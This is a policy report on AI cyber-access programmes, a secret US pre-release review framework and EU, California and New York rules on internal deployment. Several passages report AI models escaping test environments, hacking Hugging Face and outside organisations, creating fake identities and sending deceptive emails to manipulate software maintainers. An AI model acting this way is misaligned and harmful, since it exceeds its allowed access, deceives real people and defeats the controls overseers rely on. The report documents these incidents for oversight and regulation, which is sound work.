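OpenAI's longer-term answer to the problem of access is Daybreak, which gives approved defenders its cybersecurity models and tools. Daybreak includes the older Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. In June OpenAI wrote that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and in August it expanded the programme to two tiers.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the first tier, Daybreak Blue, for most defenders. This tier offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that often block security work. The second tier, Daybreak Red, offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for security research, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. Sol completed 1.5% with its normal filters and only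 2% through Daybreak Blue, because the model itself still refuses most of them.

Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use, limits them to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password less useful. OpenAI did not mention any government role in approving applicants, whereas Anthropic later involved the government in its reviews for the most permissive tier of Mythos access.

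Daybreak is also meant to reach institutions that Glasswing mostly left out. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and the intended recipients include state and local governments, critical infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* adds training and technical help, which a small water company may need more than the model.

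OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing a system card for it, so customers could apply for a model that rarely refuses requests before outsiders could read the full safety results. OpenAI said the model had stayed below the company's Critical threshold and promised further evaluations later. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that days earlier, OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

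## The unpublished US framework and its trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for a standing, voluntary process for government review of new frontier models. Agencies finished designing the framework for that process by 1 August but have refused to publish it. The names of the organisations that get models early are not public either. The best evidence of how the process works is an index of withheld documents that the government produced in October, which describes messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared.

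### What the order says

The order's review process focuses on hacking. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Such a benchmark could miss a model that is dangerous mainly in biology, or one that hacks poorly but ignores its instructions.

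The same section describes a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to select "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order counts them back from an earlier date, when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". The sequence is therefore:

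| Stage | Who gets the model | How long it lasts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer | The company's own staff | No limit | The developer |
| 2. Government | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days | The developer offers access; the NSA director decides whether the model is covered |
| 3. Trusted partners | Selected organisations | No limit | The developer and the government together |
| 4. Public | Any eligible customer | – | The developer |

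The order does not limit the third stage or require the fourth, so a developer could follow it exactly and still leave a model with trusted partners for a year.

A separate section of the order, on upgrading the country's defences, directs CISA to help state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This is an instruction to an agency, so a rural hospital cannot demand anything under it. The order provides no new money. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that it is unclear how agencies would fund the extra tools and services.

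The clause on licensing is narrower than officials' statements about it suggest. It provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use this section as the legal basis for a licence, but the clause does not stop them from using other powers, as Commerce did in June. Under a later clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that officials reject as a partner cannot sue under the order.

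The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary review can leave gaps if a major developer stays out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Taking part also has drawbacks for developers, which may face probing questions about a model's design and training data. And if the government collects sensitive details about the most capable models, hackers can target the government as well as the developers.

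The government has reasons besides testing to want early access. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Some of the agencies that help decide which models are dangerous are therefore also trying to obtain advanced models for their own work.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

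The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. When many organisations scan the same software with similar models, they find the same flaws and send the maintainers duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches come first. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and that open-source software providers are taking part.

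Better coordination would help, because many of the vulnerabilities Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers remain unfixed. But the announcement did not name any participating companies or explain the terms of participation. The clearinghouse also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats. That law has needed repeated short extensions, and a senior official conceded at the launch that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

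The White House announcement does not give Gold Eagle a say over who gets a model, but three days later CNBC reported that it would have one. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays the CNBC report, two people familiar with the matter said the administration was now dictating which companies could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak would need government approval. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of this. According to Quartz's summary, developers would need Washington's agreement before bringing partners into any launch.

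A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

The October index makes that denial hard to accept in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index lists 28 records, nearly all emails, sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. The government says these records identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", and that the names came from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. So the companies apparently proposed names and the government cleared them.

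The first of these records dates from the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. The index doesn't show which company got which email, so it is unclear whether officials could veto customers for that launch. But OpenAI had described officials only being told who the partners were, and clearing partners means more than that.

CNBC's source may still have been wrong about Gold Eagle. The customer lists went to the cyber director's office, but Gold Eagle belongs to the Treasury, so the White House could have gained a say over partners through an office other than the one the source named. The index contains no record of Gold Eagle's terms of participation.

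### The seven-page framework

The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the framework had met its deadline but that the White House would not disclose its contents. The next day, officials went through it with selected companies. Nolan (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and says the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

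Three of those companies had already helped shape it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Consulting the companies that build the models makes sense, because officials could easily write an unworkable rule without them, but nobody outside the process had a chance to object to the companies' requests.

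Most of what is known about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings, as reported in Axios' *Scoop*.

| Subject | Known or reported | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks | The classified threshold, and any definition of those terms |
| Review | Up to 30 days, by officials from several parts of the administration | The tests, and what happens if a model does badly |
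| Trusted partners | The government clears names from developers' customer lists | The names and the criteria |
| Appeals | The order creates no enforceable rights | Whether a rejected company gets reasons or a second hearing |
| Legal basis | The government points to a draft executive order from May | The draft |

Sources told Axios that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. If they are right, officials have wide discretion over which models count, and developers could not tell whether their models were covered even if the seven-page framework were published.

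It is unclear whose employees another reported rule would restrict. During the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in a secure environment with detailed records of who used them. Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff, which would be significant because internal deployment has so far escaped most outside control. But the order calls for protections against insider risk and theft of intellectual property when the *government* has access, so the rule may be about federal employees. Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would come late, because officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. By then a developer may have been using the model for months, including to build the next one.

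The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and reportedly says that nothing in it restricts them after release. One practical argument for this is that a 30-day review in Washington cannot control a Chinese model already on thousands of computers. But the exclusion also limits what the framework can achieve. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. If open models keep pace, the framework will cover models whose developers already cooperate with the government but miss many others that attackers could use.

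### Companies outside the room

Companies that did not attend the meetings had to rely on press reports. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says that trusted-partner status may be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", but that companies do not know how to get it. Semafor reported a similar worry that developers might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. That would weaken the framework, because a voluntary scheme covers only the companies that join.

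Some small developers also told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", even if the government never meant its review as an endorsement. Makers of open models were unsure whether they could submit them for review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues more generally that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. This advantage is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Large developers whose models are reviewed also face delays that exempt competitors avoid.

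Groups that seldom agree about regulation criticised the secrecy. Several senators wrote to the administration in August asking for information about the framework, and by September a coalition from the left and right was calling for it to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter federal rules, compared AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that a secret testing regime conflicts with the rule of law.

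The administration defends the secrecy by saying that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. This argument is persuasive for the benchmark, because a published test would show foreign hackers which abilities worry the NSA most, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Partner names are also sensitive, for the same reason that Glasswing's partners wanted confidentiality.

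These arguments do not explain why the selection criteria are secret. Anthropic has published eligibility rules for its own access programme since October, including rules for the tier whose applicants it reviews with the US government. A power company can therefore read many of Anthropic's requirements before applying, but not the government's.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggests a way to publish more without revealing the tests. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It also objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work under government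 contracts, assess the models while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies took part and what the framework's legal basis was. It did not request the classified benchmark.

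| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Protect Democracy files its requests |
| 1 September | It sues the four agencies for faster disclosure |
| Mid-September | The White House science office releases 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out |
| 15 September | Protect Democracy narrows its request to four kinds of record |
| 30 October | The government withholds all 30 records it found, 60 pages in total |

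Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies outside it cannot learn why officials excluded them. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) adds that the information loses its value quickly, because each new model goes through the review before anyone can examine the rules, and because California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

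*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that the 132 pages of the first release revealed only that two senior science officials had taken part in the discussions. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the October refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

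The government's reasons for withholding the framework have changed. In August a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which implied that the framework was not classified. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. In October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Officials may have classified the document since August, or it may contain details of the benchmark. If it contains those details, officials could normally release the rest, but they wrote in their letter that they could not reasonably separate any part of any record.

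They also claimed an exemption that protects internal deliberations and legal advice. This exemption fits the draft executive order better than the finished framework, because officials had already reviewed the framework with several companies. The draft order is the only record the government identified as showing its legal authority for the framework and Gold Eagle. It is dated 24 May, nine days before the signed order, and includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department lawyers who advise the president. The public still has no explanation of the framework's legal basis beyond the order itself.

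Confidentiality is easiest to justify for the customer lists, because a bank may not want its competitors or hackers to know which model it uses. But the government could withhold the names and still disclose how many partners it has cleared, in which industries, and how many it has refused. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### Foreign governments

The order does not mention foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond to repeated questions. In June, before the framework existed, Anthropic reportedly included the EU's cybersecurity agency in the expansion of Glasswing after consulting Washington.

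Britain has the most to lose, because its AI Security Institute has tested many of the leading American models. In July the institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. The institute did not fully understand why the models had moved beyond the test environment.

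These results show the value of a second government tester, since the institute found and published behaviour that a test of hacking skill alone might miss. They also show a risk in sharing models more widely, because the institute's controls failed to keep the models away from real targets. A US official could reasonably ask for better controls before sending the institute a more capable model.

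In September, new models were reportedly withheld from the institute, though it is not clear that the framework was the reason. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Even without a ban, the framework might delay British tests. If a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before any other trusted partner, and then selects those partners together with US officials, the institute has to wait out the 30 days and may need American agreement to be selected.

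A gap in British testing would matter more because the main American testers have also stopped publishing reports. Officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo. If CAISI cannot publish and the British institute cannot get the models in time, a bank or hospital deciding whether to use one will have to rely on the developer's own account and on any private evaluators the developer gives access to.

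### Is this a licence?

Critics argue that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress piece also by Conner, bases this argument on the order of events. The administration ruled out licensing on 2 June, but within weeks it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. It then finished a review framework and kept it secret.

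The article concedes that none of these steps creates a licensing system, but argues that a company that has watched all of them will not treat the next request as optional. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political side and calls the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The administration replies that developers choose whether to take part and when to release. The text of the order supports this, and the Congressional Research Service also says the order stops short of formal licensing. No public document shows the government punishing a developer for refusing a review under the framework. The action against Anthropic came before the framework existed, and officials attributed it to a reported failure of Fable 5's safeguards. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action may have been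 legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The evidence supports the critics more strongly on partners than on public release. According to the government's own index, officials cleared organisations for early access over almost three months. For an organisation, needing official clearance before it can use a product is much the same as needing a licence. On public release, the critics rely mainly on the events of June and July, which show that developers have good reason to fear a refusal but do not show that the framework itself gives officials a veto.

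Some of the warnings go beyond the evidence. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving early access to the Republican National Committee and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the example identifies a weakness, because outsiders would have no way to detect such a choice.

Formal licensing systems normally include protections such as published standards, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal. The administration has not had to provide any of these because the framework is officially voluntary. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work where others can see and question it. That would not make the decisions easier, and a civilian agency might know less about hacking than the NSA.

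The withheld emails could resolve much of the dispute about partners. A judge or a congressional committee could compare the customer lists with the replies to find out whether officials removed any names.

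## What EU, California and New York law requires before public release

None of the three main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a public report once the model goes to outside users, even if there are only fifty, and the EU's AI Act probably applies in full from the first European customer. Later selling the model to the public adds few new duties. While only the developer's own staff use the model, the two state laws require some confidential reporting, and lawyers disagree about how far the EU rules apply.

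### One model at three stages

Suppose a large American developer trains a new model, which its staff use for two months. The developer then gives the model to fifty partners, including a bank in New York and a power company in Germany, to use on their own systems. Later it sells the model to the public.

| | Only the developer's staff | Fifty partners | General sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Probably all duties, from the first customer in the EU | All duties |
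| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, confidential risk summaries, incident reports | The same, plus a public report on the model | Nothing new, unless the model has changed substantially |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, plus a statement identifying the company | The same, plus a public report on the model | Nothing new, unless the model has changed substantially |

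None of these laws requires the developer to explain how it chose the fifty partners, or entitles an organisation it turned down to reasons.

Only two of the three laws applied during 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, almost four months after Project Glasswing started. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

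Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework or report on internal use. The EU's AI Act has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

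### When a model enters the EU market

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is what a company builds around it, with an interface, tools and permissions. The duties for models start when a company places one on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. Systems can also come under the Act when a company puts them into service, by supplying them to a customer for first use or by using them itself.

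A model can be placed on the market without a public offer or a minimum number of customers, so the contract with the German power company would probably count, even if no one else in Europe could use the model yet. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Even if the developer called the arrangement a test, the power company would be doing real work by looking for flaws in its own systems.

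The developer could avoid the question by choosing only partners outside the EU. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were American, but several have large European operations. If the EU's cybersecurity agency joined in June, as the Financial Times reported, Mythos Preview had probably reached the EU market by then.

Internal use is harder to classify. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a paper from MIT, argue that the Act reaches most of it:

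1. A company that runs an AI system for its own work in the EU puts that system into service "for own use".
2. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
3. Developers nearly always connect an internal model to tools, code and computing infrastructure, which makes it part of a system.

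The same recital weakens this argument by excluding models that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say that this exception covers a research assistant for its own staff. The Commission could answer that a model that writes most of a product's code is essential to the product, and that, under the recital, models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide courts but do not create duties by themselves, so this one does not settle the question for either side. The argument also covers only use inside the EU, and a developer could limit the model to its American staff.

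Another exemption covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper interpret it narrowly, as covering, for example, a model built to study deception but not one that speeds up the development of the next commercial product.

### The duties for systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that the model will reach it. If the developer plans to sell the model in Europe, the notification can be due during training, months before release. Officials then learn that a model is coming, but not how the developer's staff will use it before release.

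The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. Signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before any sale. They also have to report serious incidents, such as a major cybersecurity breach, even if they never release the model.

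Regulators learn much less about an internal model than about one on the market. The most detailed document under the Code is the Model Report, which contains test results and describes what the model can do. The developer has to submit this report only when it places the model on the market. Until then, according to Kwon and Casper, officials mainly have the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. If giving one European partner access counts as placing a model on the market, the report is due when that partner gets access, even if this is before the public launch.

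The Code also leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. A developer could rate internal use as low-risk because it trusts its employees, even if the internal version has fewer safeguards.

### What counts as deployment in the United States

Under both state laws, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces SB 53's definition, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats it almost word for word.

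The fifty partners are third parties using the model on their own systems, so the developer must publish a transparency report by the day they start. The report gives the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all of this in a system card.

This definition matters for Glasswing because Anthropic treated the public announcement as the release of Mythos Preview, although many partners had already used the model for several weeks. SB 53 makes that harder to justify. If the partners were using the model mainly to protect their own software during those weeks, the transparency report was due when they started. Anthropic could reply that the partners were mainly evaluating the model, and outsiders cannot check this because the contracts are not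 public.

### Internal use under the state laws

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from its own use of a model. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight, and how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally".

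Neither law defines "extensively". Ten engineers trying a model for a week would probably not count, and a whole company writing code with it every day probably would. The developer decides whether anything between those two counts.

A large developer also has to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. In New York it will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and could already know some of the partners. The requirements differ slightly on timing, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes them as matching. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state in writing, while in New York the office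 has to agree.

Both states keep these summaries confidential. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, amendments removed internal risk assessments from SB 53's public disclosure requirements. Secrecy may make developers more candid, and it keeps details of a dangerous model away from hackers. But the state receives only a summary, and neither law provides a way to check it against the underlying tests.

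The laws also cover only very large harms. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A faulty AI-written patch that stopped a bank's payments for a day would normally fall outside both laws.

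### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle critical safety risks | None in the act |
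| Registration | None | Statement renewed at least every two years |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident. Three involve harm: a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

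In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Published accounts mention no deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so SB 53 did not require a report of either incident unless the model had deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes. The EU's Code defines a serious incident more broadly and would more plausibly cover both. Even when California receives reports, the public will see only anonymised totals, beginning in 2027. New York's first report is due a year later.

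SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Other employees, including most engineers, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and amendments removed contractors from the new protections. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates and inform the company's directors each quarter.

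New York's registration rule is the closest thing to a precondition in either state. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current statement with the new office. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models, so the rule is much more like registering a business than licensing a product. A company that does not file can be fined $1,000 a day.

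Only the attorney general can sue for the larger fines, and only against large developers. California and New York can both penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. This power is of little use when a developer has promised only to "consider" a precaution. The state fines are small for a frontier developer, and California cut its maximum from $10 million while the bill was in the legislature. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $600 million.

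SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A contract that forbade publishing a report on an unreleased model would therefore probably prevail. Nobody outside the process knows whether the agreements under the US government's unpublished framework contain such terms. The RAISE Act has no matching clause, but both laws let developers redact reports to protect national security or trade secrets.

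### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the office can evaluate models before release and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

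On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall over specific incidents. A recall from the EU market would not necessarily stop the developer's staff in California from using the model. The office also has few people for such technical work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

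So far the known enforcement consists of requests for information.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models |
| 9 October | Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the summer incidents |
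| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January |

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions in August. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the Commission sent both companies its requests about the summer incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

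Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission had told Bloomberg it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, a fine or a recall.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers who doubt this point out that both incidents happened during tests, and that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The exemption has an exception for real-world testing, but this does not clearly help the Commission, because it was written for planned trials and these companies had not meant to test anything on outside organisations.

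People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then examine whether a company that sells a model in Europe had properly assessed its risks over the model's whole life, including the months before the sale, without regulating the test itself. The case against OpenAI looks stronger than the research exemption alone would suggest, because the agent that escaped reportedly ran on a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on public sale on 9 July. The Commission would still have to show that the pre-release version and the product were legally the same model.

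The answer will affect other developers too. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If tests are fully exempt, the EU could regulate a model that a hospital buys, but not the same model if it had broken into that hospital's systems during a laboratory test a month earlier.

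### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

In a January 2026 paper, published before any of these incidents, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, and found three gaps in how they treat internal use. The paper's examples include Anthropic using AI to write about 90% of its code, OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and Elon Musk's plan for the Grok model to read more than 100 million social media posts and videos a day. Companies use most of these models for research or to run a business while still developing them, which makes it hard to say when development ends and deployment begins.

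The first gap is uncertain scope. The state laws don't define "extensively," and it is unclear what the EU's research exemption covers. The problem is sharper in the bill in Congress. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but would ban only non-compliant deployment, which it defines as access outside the developer's custody. A company could use a very capable model internally for years without triggering the ban. The summer incidents confirm this gap more clearly than the other gaps, because lawyers and officials now disagree about the research exemption in a real case.

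The second concerns timing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and gives it new tools through February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company rates each change as minor, it never has to update its disclosures between quarterly summaries. Mythos Preview, which was used outside Anthropic, offers some support for this concern, since Anthropic kept the name for a noticeably stronger version. Under SB 53, the developer's own framework determines whether such a change is substantial enough to require a new public report.

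Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its own threshold for faster research is a closer match because it concerns internal use. The company's position had changed in about two weeks, well within one three-month reporting period. The public learned of the change from investor documents required by securities law, not from a report under SB 53.

The third gap is that regulators cannot ask about a system they do not know exists. Users complain about public products, journalists write about them and researchers test them, but none of this happens with a model that stays inside a company. After the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. This supports the paper, except that an internal model can become very visible when it attacks somebody else. The AI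 Office was able to send detailed questions after the attack, but ordinary use before an accident remains hidden.

Regulators have at least started to look at that use. In November the AI Office briefed an advisory group on incidents and the automation of AI research, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Kwon and Casper describe several possible fixes without choosing among them. A law could apply once a company relies on a model for important work or connects it to sensitive infrastructure, whatever the company calls the activity. This would target the right cases, but regulators would depend on the company to report them. A limit on the total computing power a model may use before an assessment would be easier to check, but it would also cover harmless work and could miss a dangerous model that uses little computing power. Regulators could also demand the test data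 behind the confidential summaries and inspect records of changes to a model. That would require secure facilities and experts, and the EU's evaluation unit is small even for its present duties.

### The three proposals in Congress

Three other federal proposals would go further than the state laws, but none had become law as of 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could still apply.

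Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to build towards beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its effect on early access would depend heavily on the meaning of "release". If the word covers access by any outside user, as "deploy" does in California, a developer would need approval before giving the model to fifty partner companies. If it means general sale, the developer could give them the model without approval.

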